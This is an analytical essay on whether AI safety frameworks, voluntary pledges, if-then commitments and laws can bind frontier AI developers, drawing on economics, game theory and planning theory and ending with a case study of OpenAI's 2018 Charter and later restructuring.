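# Whether long-range AI safety plans and governance blueprints can bind developers

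## What it takes for a plan to bind a developer

AI safety plans and governance blueprints are documents in which companies, governments and campaigners set out how AI development should go over the coming years or decades. Some contain a company's promises about its own models. Others are laws or treaties, or proposals for them. Nearly all are meant to influence frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In the United States these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that all five signed a joint safety commitment at the White House in September 2026.

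A company's main plan is usually its safety framework, a published document on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its models, such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it measures them and decides how much risk to accept, what it does to reduce them, and who inside the company has the authority to decide. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would have scored 54%. The grades cover only what the documents promise, and a company's practice may be better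 or worse.

Government blueprints rely more on reporting duties, outside tests and penalties. The most ambitious also include a pace limit, which restricts how fast or how far AI capabilities may grow.

### The counterfactual test

A plan binds a developer when it makes the developer act differently than it otherwise would have and accept some disadvantage in doing so. Kept promises are not enough to show this, because the developer may have promised only what it was going to do anyway.

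Political scientists have already had this argument about treaties. By the early 1990s, a group of scholars had concluded that enforcement was overrated, because states comply with most of their treaties with very little of it. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied that states choose which treaties to sign, and mostly choose undemanding ones. They compared this to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes, because it now plays Haydn when it might have played Mahler, which is harder. They preferred to measure a treaty's depth, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

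Nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan. Downs and colleagues suggested two crude substitutes: conditions when an agreement was signed and the trend before then. For an AI developer, one could add the behaviour of rivals that made no such promise. The best evidence probably comes from cases where following the plan clearly cost the developer money, such as a delayed release or a refused contract, though companies also delay releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

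A plan fails to bind when the developer drops, weakens or ignores it because following it has become burdensome. A plan can also fail through lack of foresight, when the developer follows it but it misses the real problem or creates a new one. The well-known arguments against long-range planning in complex societies are mostly about foresight. Stelling and colleagues found signs of both weaknesses in the same documents. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has listed yet, which is a foresight problem. Most also used non-binding phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development.

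Making a plan hard to change helps bind a developer that is looking for a way out, but it makes things worse if the plan was mistaken. Adaptive governance, meaning rules built to be revised on a schedule or when new evidence arrives, accepts some risk that developers will escape their commitments in order to reduce the risk of locking in a mistake. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments between versions without a clear justification. Unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell learning from backsliding.

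### Degrees of obligation

How hard a plan is to escape depends largely on who can rewrite it and what happens to a developer that breaks it.

| Form | Who can change it | What breaking it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Public goal: a published target that the company reports on but does not promise to meet | The company, at any time | Some embarrassment |
| Revisable company commitment | The company, usually through its executives or board | Reputation, and perhaps a weaker position in a negligence suit |
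| Corporate charter or contract | Directors and shareholders under company law, or both parties to the contract | A lawsuit, if someone has the right to sue and bothers to |
| Statute | The legislature | Fines or court orders, if a regulator or prosecutor acts |
| Treaty with verification | The member states; one state can often leave after giving notice | Exposure by inspectors, then whatever penalties the other members impose |

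A charter here means a legal founding document. A statement of principles that a company calls a charter belongs in the second row. A treaty binds states, and it binds a developer only if a government imposes the obligation on that developer.

Most of what developers have signed, including their pledges to governments, falls in the second row. The White House commitment is self-regulatory, and "morally binding" is about the strongest description anyone has given it. But the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). In the same week, several of them signed ten further principles in Britain, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

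*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of AI governance instruments, criticizes voluntary commitments because the companies define what safety means, judge whether they have achieved it, and revise the commitments on their own. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford gives the example of Google, which announced in 2018 that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition. But Wildeford also explains that such commitments can still matter in court, because courts often judge whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. Once enough developers adopt a precaution, a developer that skips it is in a worse legal position if something goes wrong.

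A single arrangement can also fit more than one row. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that it provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation of the company's own framework. The state therefore sets the maximum fine, but the company writes the commitments it can be fined for breaking, and what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fine is also small compared with spending on AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the pledges for OpenAI's Stargate data center project at $500 billion over four years, a rate at which $1 million covers about four minutes.

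### Why the best promise to make can be the worst to keep

A developer can break a promise it made in good faith. One reason is what economists call time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce is not the best one to carry out when the time comes, even if nothing unexpected has happened in between.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) is the classic treatment, and one of its examples is a flood plain. The best outcome is that nobody builds houses there. A government could try to achieve this by announcing that it will never pay for dams. But once the houses are standing, building the dams is the best thing to do. People expect this, so they build the houses, and the government builds the dams.

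Kydland and Prescott showed that the problem is general. A later decision affects welfare both directly and through what people did earlier because they expected it. By the time the policymaker decides, those earlier actions can't be changed, so a sensible policymaker ignores the decision's effect on them. The decision will therefore match the original plan only if expectations didn't influence the earlier actions or those actions didn't affect welfare. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained in *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) that this problem doesn't require a conflict between the government and its citizens. The result shifted economists' attention from individual decisions to institutions that could make commitments binding, and it led to central bank reforms in many countries from the early 1990s.

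A promise to pause AI development follows the same pattern. The company benefits early, by attracting recruits who care about safety and gaining patience from regulators and perhaps some restraint from rivals. It has to make the sacrifice later, when a valuable model is nearly ready. By then it has already received much of the benefit, so even well-meaning managers may conclude that breaking the promise is best. Regulators and rivals can foresee this, and if they do, the company gains less from making the promise in the first place.

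A developer can make a promise believable by setting up a penalty in advance for breaking it. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) imagined a house buyer who makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, or forfeit $5,000. The seller can believe his refusal to go higher because doing so would cost him the extra $5,000. Schelling made a similar point about corporations, whose legal privileges include the "right" to be sued. Without it, no one would lend a company money or sign a contract with it. He also warned that if the other side can see room for judgement in a threat, they will expect the person making it to use that room. The same seems true of promises.

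The usual emblem of self-binding is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Jon Elster's chapter *Ulysses Revisited* (2000) lists the main techniques: remove the tempting option, penalize it, delay it, or avoid learning that it exists. A developer could remove an option by giving outsiders a veto over releases, or delay one by accepting a notice period before any change to its framework. Elster later came to doubt that politics works like this. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he quotes the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people "never try to bind themselves, only to bind others", and finds it too stark but closer to the truth than his own earlier view. Ulysses also constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears, and a developer that lobbies for a law covering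 the whole industry may mainly want to bind its competitors.

### If-then commitments

AI companies have mostly settled on the if-then commitment, a promise to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a specified capability, and to delay if those safeguards are missing. Anthropic's promise to pause, which lasted from 2023 to 2026, was one such commitment.

A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, gives an example of a commitment that takes effect when a model reaches a set level of ability, called a capability threshold. Here the threshold is the ability to coach someone through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. A model meets this threshold if its help would give a hypothetical person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise, a better than one in ten chance of succeeding. The developer may then release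 the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined user's attempts to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

Commitments that require safeguards only once a model reaches a capability threshold are attractive because people who disagree about the future can sign the same text. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon think it will bring important safeguards soon, while those who don't expect them at all think it will require little more than some testing. For the same reason, a signature proves little. A developer that thinks the threshold is far away gives up almost nothing by signing, and finds out what it has promised only when a model gets close.

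Even then, people can dispute whether a model has reached the threshold. Nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would involve novices actually building weapons, so most tests use much easier tasks, such as answering biology questions. A model that fails these tests is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. Somebody then has to make a judgement when a delay would be most expensive. The primer recommends leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards are due before the model clearly reaches the threshold.

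The Carnegie Endowment primer acknowledges that today's commitments may address the wrong risks, but argues that perfect foresight isn't necessary because some safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, help against many dangers. But its author, who helped develop the idea, does not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and thinks regulation will have to follow.

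### Two developers and a pause

An example shows how much a developer must lose by breaking a promise for the promise to bind. Suppose two developers each choose whether to pause or proceed. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 1, B gets 10 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 10, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

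Without any promises, A does better by proceeding whatever B does. A gets 10 rather than 8 if B pauses, and 4 rather than 1 if B proceeds. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 4 each, when they could have had 8 each by pausing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Wildeford sees in the real competition between AI companies.

Suppose A promises to pause and loses C if it breaks the promise. If B pauses, A gets 8 by keeping the promise and 10 − C by breaking it, so A keeps it only if C is more than 2. If B proceeds, A gets 1 by keeping the promise and 4 − C by breaking it, so C must be more than 3. A penalty of 2.5 is therefore enough only if B also pauses. If A doesn't know what B will do but thinks B will pause with probability q, A keeps the promise when C is more than 3 − q. With a penalty of 2.5, A must think B is more likely than not to pause.

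Suppose both developers promise to pause, and each faces a penalty of 2.5 for breaking the promise. Both pausing is now stable, because each gets 8 and would get only 7.5 by proceeding while the other pauses. But both proceeding is also stable. Each then gets 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, which is still more than it would get by pausing alone. Without the promises, each would have gotten 4, so a promise with too small a penalty can leave both developers worse off.

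That is one reason to want an escape clause, wording that lets the promiser relax a commitment under stated conditions, such as a rival going ahead without safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests one. In the example, the clause cancels both A's promise and the penalty whenever B proceeds, so A never ends up with 1 or 1.5, and a penalty just above 2 is enough. But A has to be able to see what B is doing. And if B has promised nothing, B proceeds, the clause takes effect and A proceeds too. Both get 4, as they would have without a plan, so by the counterfactual test the promise has bound nobody. For cases where acting alone would hurt the developer and be ineffective, AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks these companies' commitments, recommends that a developer instead promise to act once it has assurance that all the other frontier developers will, and explain how it could get that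 assurance.

In practice, the figures of 2 and 3 would change with the promise, because the more a promise demands, the more there is to gain from breaking it. In Downs and colleagues' model of two states cutting tariffs, the threat of two periods of retaliation was enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation could not sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The scholars they were criticizing would answer that most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, and should be met with consultation more than punishment. This argument has some merit for AI, where a company may miss a deadline because nobody has yet invented the safeguard it promised.

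Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, asked what happens when developers can choose whether to make an enforceable promise. In their simulated race, a developer can work safely, which is slower and costs more, or cut corners. The winner takes a large prize, but a winner that cut corners may suffer a disaster and lose everything. Successful strategies spread because other developers copy them. When cutting corners makes work 1.5 times as fast, developers choose safety unprompted if the chance of disaster is above about 78%. Below about 33%, the group as a whole does better by cutting corners. Between those two thresholds, the group would be better off working safely, but developers cut corners anyway.

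The researchers then let pairs of developers in the model pledge to work safely, with a penalty for those who pledged and cheated but none for those who openly declined. Unsafe work became less common in the middle range of risk, where it was the problem, and continued where the risk was low. Punishing every developer that cut corners, whether or not it had pledged, also suppressed fast work at low risk. When punishing a cheat slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledged, raced anyway and got away with it. In the model, a disaster wipes out only the careless developer's own winnings. If bystanders' losses counted too, there would be fewer cases in which cutting corners was best for everyone.

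## Why long-range plans for complex societies fail, and the replies

A large enough penalty can make a developer follow a bad plan. For much of the twentieth century, philosophers, economists and planners argued about why long-range plans for whole societies go wrong even when people carry them out faithfully. They were mostly concerned with socialist economies, city planning and attempts to keep everyone employed. Some of their arguments apply to AI much better than others.

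### Predictions that change what they predict

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton drew up the standard list of causes of unanticipated consequences in his 1936 article *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. People often know too little, and may have to act before they can learn more. They make errors, typically by assuming that what worked before will work again. They may want one result so badly that they don't consider the others, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest". A company with a valuable model almost ready for release is an obvious candidate for this. People may also act on basic values and treat the consequences as irrelevant.

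Merton also noticed that a public prediction can change what it predicts. Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated while workers grew more miserable. By Merton's account, socialist preaching encouraged workers to organize, and their unions then slowed the process Marx described. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a modern example, in which algorithms that predict house prices influence what people pay, and those prices then shape the next round of predictions. Similarly, if a widely read AI plan relies on a forecast that some dangerous capability is three years away, rival developers may try to reach it sooner.

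### What planners can't know

Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict the course of history. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he reasoned that the growth of knowledge affects what happens in society. Nobody can predict what people will know in the future, because anyone who could would know it already.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because it rules out only forecasts of a discovery's content. People can still expect discoveries of some general kind and prepare for several. According to Kolt and colleagues, the computing power used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024, and anyone who had extended that trend partway through would have forecast the rest well. But Popper also argued that history has no laws of development. A trend can stop at any time, and a plan that depends on it then loses its basis.

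Popper's alternative was piecemeal engineering. A reformer may have ideals for society as a whole but pursues them through small adjustments, "always on the look-out for the unavoidable unwanted consequences of any reform" (quoted in Econlib's *fine tuning policy*). Such a reformer avoids changes so large that nobody could tell which cause had which effect. Popper also worried that remaking society from a blueprint "demands a strong centralized rule of a few" (quoted in the 1951 article *The Politics of Democracy*).

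The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was more concerned with what planners don't know about the present. He granted that a committee of experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But an economy also depends on knowledge of particular times and places, such as which machine is standing idle or which ship is leaving half empty. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and statistics can't convey it to a central planner, because compiling them lumps together things that differ in ways that matter. Prices do better, because if tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people everywhere use less of it, and hardly any of them need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

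AI developers hold most of the local knowledge about AI. Their engineers know which test results looked odd and which safeguards irritate paying customers, and legislators generally don't. This is one reason to let companies write their own safety frameworks, though they also have the strongest incentives to write lenient ones.

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974), Hayek argued that where results depend on how a great many separate elements connect, science can offer only "pattern predictions". A spectator who knows the rules of a ball game can say what sort of moves to expect, but to predict the score, he would also need to know the state of each player's attention, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment. Hayek thought that computers could easily handle the calculations but that nobody could collect the facts, and better AI may yet test that view. Scheall, in *Lesser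 degrees of explanation*, adds that Hayek's position implies that the theoretical models may also be incomplete, so even perfect data would not be enough.

AI development fits pattern prediction well. Researchers can predict fairly accurately how a language model's training error will fall as they increase its size, data and computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which tasks the model will then be able to do. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected to "resist AIs for several years at least". OpenAI's o3 model soon solved over 25% of them, up from 2% for earlier models. Planners can therefore assume with fair confidence that models will keep improving, but not that particular abilities will arrive in particular years.

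In his lecture, Hayek also warns against treating whatever is measurable as important, a warning that applies to AI. His example was employment policy. Economists had good figures linking total spending to employment, so governments kept total spending high. In his view, this drew workers into jobs that could last only while inflation kept rising, and made later unemployment worse. Many economists would dispute that diagnosis, but AI developers face a similar temptation to overvalue what they can measure when they use biology questions to test for dangerous abilities.

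### Wicked problems and late corrections

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber taught design and city planning at Berkeley when many Americans were protesting against highways and urban renewal in their cities. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, Rittel and Webber (1973) called planning problems like these "wicked", meaning tricky or malignant. They contrasted them with "tame" problems, such as solving an equation, where everyone can agree on what the problem is and whether somebody has solved it.

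Rittel and Webber listed ten properties of wicked problems, several of which concern the difficulty of defining the problem. Poverty, for example, can be seen as a lack of income, skills, or health, and each diagnosis suggests a different remedy, so choosing a definition already means choosing a plan. The same is true of AI safety. People who worry mainly about theft of dangerous models want better security, while people who worry about competition between companies want agreements or laws to slow everyone down.

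It is also hard to tell whether a remedy has worked. Rittel and Webber imagined a city where crime keeps rising after more police are hired, but a little more slowly than the economy grows. Nobody can rerun the period with fewer police, so supporters can claim that crime would otherwise have risen faster, while critics can call the policy a failure. Anyone who asks whether a safety plan changed a developer's behavior faces the same problem.

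The most important property of wicked problems for long-range planning is that every solution is a "one-shot operation". A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then easily remove it. An experimental curriculum stays with the pupils into adult life. Attempts to undo the damage create more wicked problems. Parts of AI development are like this too. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and other people copy them, the developer can't retrieve every copy.

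David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the resulting dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can easily change it but doesn't know what needs changing. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was a royal commission on motor cars in the early 1900s. The commission could still have shaped almost everything about cars, but it thought the most serious problem was the dust they raised from untarred roads.

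### The argument in six steps

Put together, these writers supply the materials for a general case against long-range plans:

1. The results of a plan depend on scattered facts that planners can't collect and on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
2. People change their behavior in response to the plan, sometimes to get around it.
3. So a long-range plan for a complex society will have important effects that nobody foresaw.
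4. By the time those effects are clear, it is too late or too expensive to correct them.
5. The unforeseen harm outweighs the good that the plan does.
6. So society does better without long-range plans.

Planners do lack many of the facts (premise 1), but some plans need far fewer facts than others. A speed limit can work without anyone knowing where the drivers are going. A rule that developers must protect their most capable models from theft requires only a rough idea of what those models will be able to do in five years. A timetable for solving particular safety problems requires knowing much more. If-then commitments need less foresight because they leave the date open, though somebody still has to think of the capability in advance.

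People also adapt to plans (premise 2), which is usually what the planner wants. It becomes a problem when evading a plan is easier than complying with it. For example, a developer might split one system into several smaller ones to avoid a rule about large models. How often this happens depends on how well the rule targets the danger and on who checks compliance.

Premise 3, that big plans have effects nobody foresaw, is hard to dispute. This happens even when plans succeed. For example, chemicals that replaced ozone-destroying refrigerants turned out to warm the climate.

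Premise 4, that correction comes too late, holds much more for some decisions than for others. Rittel and Webber count both the location of a freeway and the adjustment of a tax rate as wicked problems, yet a government can change a tax rate the next year. Collingridge concluded that people who must decide in ignorance should favor options that are easy to reverse. This is sensible advice, but an AI developer can hope to lobby away a rule that is easy to reverse.

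The weakest step is the claim that unforeseen harm outweighs the good (premise 5). Merton warned in 1936 against assuming that unforeseen effects are bad. Rittel and Webber were pessimistic, but they called the professions' past record "quite spectacular" and mentioned paved streets, clean water, sewers and the near disappearance of dreaded diseases. They thought planners had already solved the easy problems, but those problems may not have seemed easy before they were solved, for instance to people in a city without sewers.

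The sceptic also needs to compare the plan with what would happen without it, since leaving things alone has unforeseen results too. Rittel and Webber cite air pollution, which nobody planned, as evidence that individual choices don't always add up to the public good. In Hayek's price system, people can learn from prices that tin is scarce, but a factory owner doesn't have to pay for smoke that drifts over someone else's house unless a law or a court requires it. AI developers are in a similar position when a model could harm people who never bought it. Popper, unlike Hayek, thought the unintended harms of markets were a reason for democratic governments to step in.

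So the argument works against fixed, detailed plans, and it works better the longer they run. It doesn't show that steering is hopeless, and most of the people who supplied its premises didn't think it was. In 1974 Hayek recommended acting like a gardener, who provides the right conditions for growth, rather than like a craftsman, who shapes every part. In 1945 he had insisted that the real dispute was over who should plan. He described competition as planning by many separate people. Planning by organized industries was a "halfway house" between competition and central planning, and he remarked that few people like it when they see it. Safety commitments drafted by a handful of AI companies look rather like that halfway house. Without them, AI development would still follow the multi-year plans of a few very large firms.

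### Muddling through

In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended how officials actually work. They compare a few options that differ slightly from current policy, choose one that enough people can agree on, and come back to the problem later. They don't rank all of society's values and then search for the best policy. Each step needs little theory because the last one serves as a guide, and a mistake is usually small enough to fix. Groups harmed by the policy will complain, which gives officials some of the scattered knowledge that Hayek cared about.

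Lindblom admitted that this method could miss excellent policies because no chain of small steps led to them. Rittel and Webber objected more harshly that small improvements can make the larger problem worse. Suppose an organization computerizes its paperwork. Costs fall, but the existing structure is now built into the machinery, so reorganizing becomes harder. Similarly, an AI company that steadily improves its filters for dangerous questions might become more comfortable with fast releases and put off a harder decision about whether to build the next model.

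Muddling through also requires that the problem change slowly enough for people to adjust, and that they can survive each mistake. Neither is guaranteed with AI. Popper's careful reformer compares expected results with actual ones, but if new models arrive every few months, a regulator may still be studying one when developers have moved on to the next.

### Complexity theory and the timing of intervention

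Kolt and colleagues, two legal scholars and a mathematician, try to preserve learning from experience while allowing for speed. They treat AI as a complex system, one whose many interacting parts make its overall behavior hard to infer from the parts. A small failure in such a system can spread, as when a power cut takes down the internet and that causes more power cuts. Many AI products share a few underlying models, so one defect can appear in thousands of places at once. The European Union's AI Act defines systemic risk in terms of effects that are actual or reasonably foreseeable. Kolt and colleagues criticize this definition because the dangerous effects in a complex system may be neither.

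Kolt and colleagues want regulators to be able to intervene early and on a large scale. They argue that the case for intervention can weaken as evidence comes in, because the chance to prevent harm shrinks while the information improves. They compare this to a pandemic, where closing a border does the most good before anyone knows how dangerous the disease is and achieves little by the time the disease is everywhere and officials know far more about it.

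An invented example shows what this depends on. Suppose regulators think there is a 20% chance that an automated trading tool has a serious flaw. If the flaw is real, it has caused 1 unit of harm so far, and that total doubles every month. Restricting the tool causes 5 units of losses a month but stops further harm from the flaw. An investigation will determine whether the flaw is real.

If the investigation takes six months, restricting the tool in the meantime causes a loss of 30 units. Without the restriction, a real flaw would do another 63 units of harm. The chance that the flaw is real is 20%, so the restriction would prevent about 13 units of harm on average, and the regulators should wait. If the investigation takes ten months, the restriction causes a loss of 50 units, but a real flaw would do another 1,023 units of harm without it. The restriction would then prevent about 205 units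 on average, so they should act at once. If they wait instead, and the flaw has reached everyone it can reach by the tenth month, they will know for certain that it is real, but a restriction will no longer prevent any harm.

This conclusion depends on the doubling. If harm grew by only 1 unit a month, waiting ten months would risk an expected 2 units, and the regulators should certainly wait. Kolt and colleagues accept that the answer depends on how closely an AI system is connected to other systems. They say the burden of acting early, such as adding a safeguard, often grows linearly, while the harm from delay multiplies. That is probably right for a safeguard on one product, but less obviously right for holding back a whole technology, where the lost benefits could also multiply. Critics of precautionary rules have long complained that the rules ignore such losses.

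This reasoning also affects how much evidence should trigger a rule. Kolt and colleagues suggest that regulators should sometimes tighten safety standards when interim test results indicate a dangerous capability, before the final results are in. They call this "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for making a good enough decision with incomplete information. A buffer in an if-then commitment serves the same purpose, because a company that waits for proof may not have it until the harm occurs.

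Scale is another difficulty, because human reviewers can't watch every copy of a widely used system. Kolt and colleagues therefore expect that automated oversight may become necessary despite its risks. They also list AI systems that evaluate other AI systems among the possible sources of dangerous feedback loops, so automated oversight could add to the problem they want it to solve.

Kolt and colleagues' other main proposal is adaptive governance, which has roots in environmental management and keeps the overall goal steady while the rules change. They looked at four major AI governance frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union. Each had some way of being changed, but none specified what information should lead to a change. They regard this as mostly acceptable, even useful, because rules that try to anticipate every contingency will miss some. They prefer broad standards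 that leave regulators room for judgement. This is a sensible reply to Hayek and Popper, but it leaves the kind of room for judgement that Schelling warned about.

### Provisional rules or firm commitments

Hugo Roger Paz, an engineering professor at the National University of Tucumán in Argentina, goes further in favouring provisional rules. In the white paper *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (December 2025), Paz objects to laws that sort AI systems into fixed risk categories, because companies learn to design around them. They may break a regulated system into parts, move some of its functions to another country, or pass the risk on to their customers. Reported compliance rises while the harm moves somewhere less visible. Paz would have regulators treat policies as hypotheses, testing them in simulations, watching what happens in practice and revising them.

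The mechanisms are plausible, and the simulated AI race by Han and colleagues shows how a model can reveal a rule's side effects before anyone adopts it. But the evidence in Paz (2025), *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, comes mainly from studies of why engineering students drop out. For instance, when a teachers' strike delayed classes in courses with long chains of prerequisites, students who couldn't absorb the delay left for good. Paz argues that the lessons transfer because students and companies both adapt strategically to rules, but acknowledges that AI governance lacks comparable data. The stakes also differ, because a university that tries a bad retention policy can do only limited damage before it tries another.

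The proposal also has an internal tension. Paz lists irreversibility among the defining features of complex systems, and says that gradual adjustment can't undo some of the paths they take. A regulator can't learn by trial and error from a mistake of that kind. Simulation is supposed to replace trial and error in such cases, but simulating a whole industry requires the facts and theory that Hayek and Scheall think people lack. A simulation may still reveal a possible side effect that nobody had considered, and Paz claims little more for it than that.

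The case for firm advance commitments rests on a different concern, the time inconsistency that Kydland and Prescott described. In their flood plain example, people build houses on the plain because they expect the government to drop its rule against building dams once the houses are there. A supporter of provisional rules could still defend the dams as learning, since the old rule no longer fits a plain with houses on it.

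An adaptive rule for AI therefore has to separate new information about danger from facts that developers have created by pressing ahead. If tests show that a required safeguard doesn't work, regulators have learned something and should change the rule. If a developer has already trained an expensive model and has customers waiting for it, regulators have learned almost nothing about whether the model is safe, but they will be under much more pressure to approve it. A rival's progress is harder to classify, because it doesn't make the developer's own model safer but may reduce the benefit of holding back.

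Supporters of firm commitments can reply to Popper and Hayek by fixing fewer things in advance. Many central banks have a fixed inflation target and change interest rates as needed. The bank doesn't have to predict the economy years ahead, and the public can still see whether it has missed its target. An AI plan could similarly fix how much risk is acceptable and who decides, and leave the particular tests and safeguards open. Measuring success would be harder, because there is no equivalent of the published inflation rate for the probability of an AI catastrophe. A developer could meet a vague risk target by estimating the risk more optimistically.

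For this reason, it matters who estimates the risk and how quickly the rules can be loosened. One arrangement would let a regulator or an independent board tighten safeguards at once, but loosen them only after a notice period and a published explanation. A developer couldn't rewrite the rules in the week its new model was ready, but until the notice period ended, it would also have to keep paying for a safeguard that everyone knew was useless.

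## OpenAI's 2018 Charter and its four-year alignment plan

When OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, it was a nonprofit laboratory with no investors and almost nothing to sell. The Charter is a page of principles meant to last until someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It contains one of the most demanding promises any AI developer has made.

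### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but it said that, for example, a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years might trigger the promise.

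This resembles an if-then commitment, except that the trigger is a rival's progress. It is demanding, because OpenAI would have to stop competing just when winning looked most valuable. If it did stop, the leading developer would have one less reason to cut corners on safety.

But the wording leaves almost everything to OpenAI's judgement, including whether a rival counts as safety-conscious. Nobody can measure whether a rival has a better-than-even chance of building AGI. If half of OpenAI's researchers put the chance at 40% and half put it at 60%, the company could defend either estimate, and only the lower one would let it continue as before. The promise also applies only when the rival is ahead. Two developers who had both made it could each sincerely believe they were slightly ahead and keep racing.

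OpenAI may also have failed to foresee problems with the promise. It works best if there is one careful leader and one main pursuer, but by 2026 several companies were training models of similar ability. If OpenAI had dropped out to help one of them, the others could have kept going. Antitrust regulators might also have objected to two of the largest AI companies agreeing not to compete.

OpenAI benefited from the Charter's promise long before keeping it could require any sacrifice. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a February 2023 essay, the company cited the promise as part of a structure that aligned its incentives with a good outcome. Kydland and Prescott's argument suggests that OpenAI would have a reason to break the promise when the time came to keep it, because it would already have gained the benefit of reassuring people.

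OpenAI has never announced that a rival has met the condition. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. By August 2026, the two companies were the leading AI labs and both were preparing to sell shares to the public, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It would be unusual for a company to offer shares while reserving the right to stop competing and help its main competitor.

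### The profit cap and the Microsoft clause

In 2019 OpenAI wanted far more money than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In its February 2023 essay, OpenAI said the cap reduced the temptation to chase unlimited profits and release something catastrophically dangerous.

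Microsoft, the largest investor, accepted another limit. Its license covered OpenAI's technology only up to AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached that point. On paper, the board could therefore deny Microsoft access to AGI.

Neither limit is still in force. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Investors received ordinary shares with no cap on returns. Under a revised agreement, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI, and an independent panel would have to confirm any claim that AGI had arrived. In April 2026 the two companies dropped the AGI clause.

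Both limits were part of legal agreements, which are usually harder to escape than published principles. But the parties to an agreement can change it if they all agree. Investors preferred uncapped returns, and OpenAI wanted their money. The cap was supposed to protect the public, which was not a party to the agreements.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement six times in nine years, by the count of Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*. Willison (2026) compared the versions year by year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*. An earlier version described AI that "safely benefits humanity", while the 2024 version is a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and doesn't mention safety. This is weaker evidence of changed priorities than many people took it to be, because the 2024 sentence closely matches the mission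 statement in the 2018 Charter, which doesn't contain the word "safely" either. OpenAI had put its safety promises in a separate part of the Charter.

### The attorneys general's conditions

State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to satisfy those of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, before it could restructure. They allowed the restructuring after OpenAI accepted several conditions. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The attorneys general also receive advance notice of major changes to OpenAI's governance.

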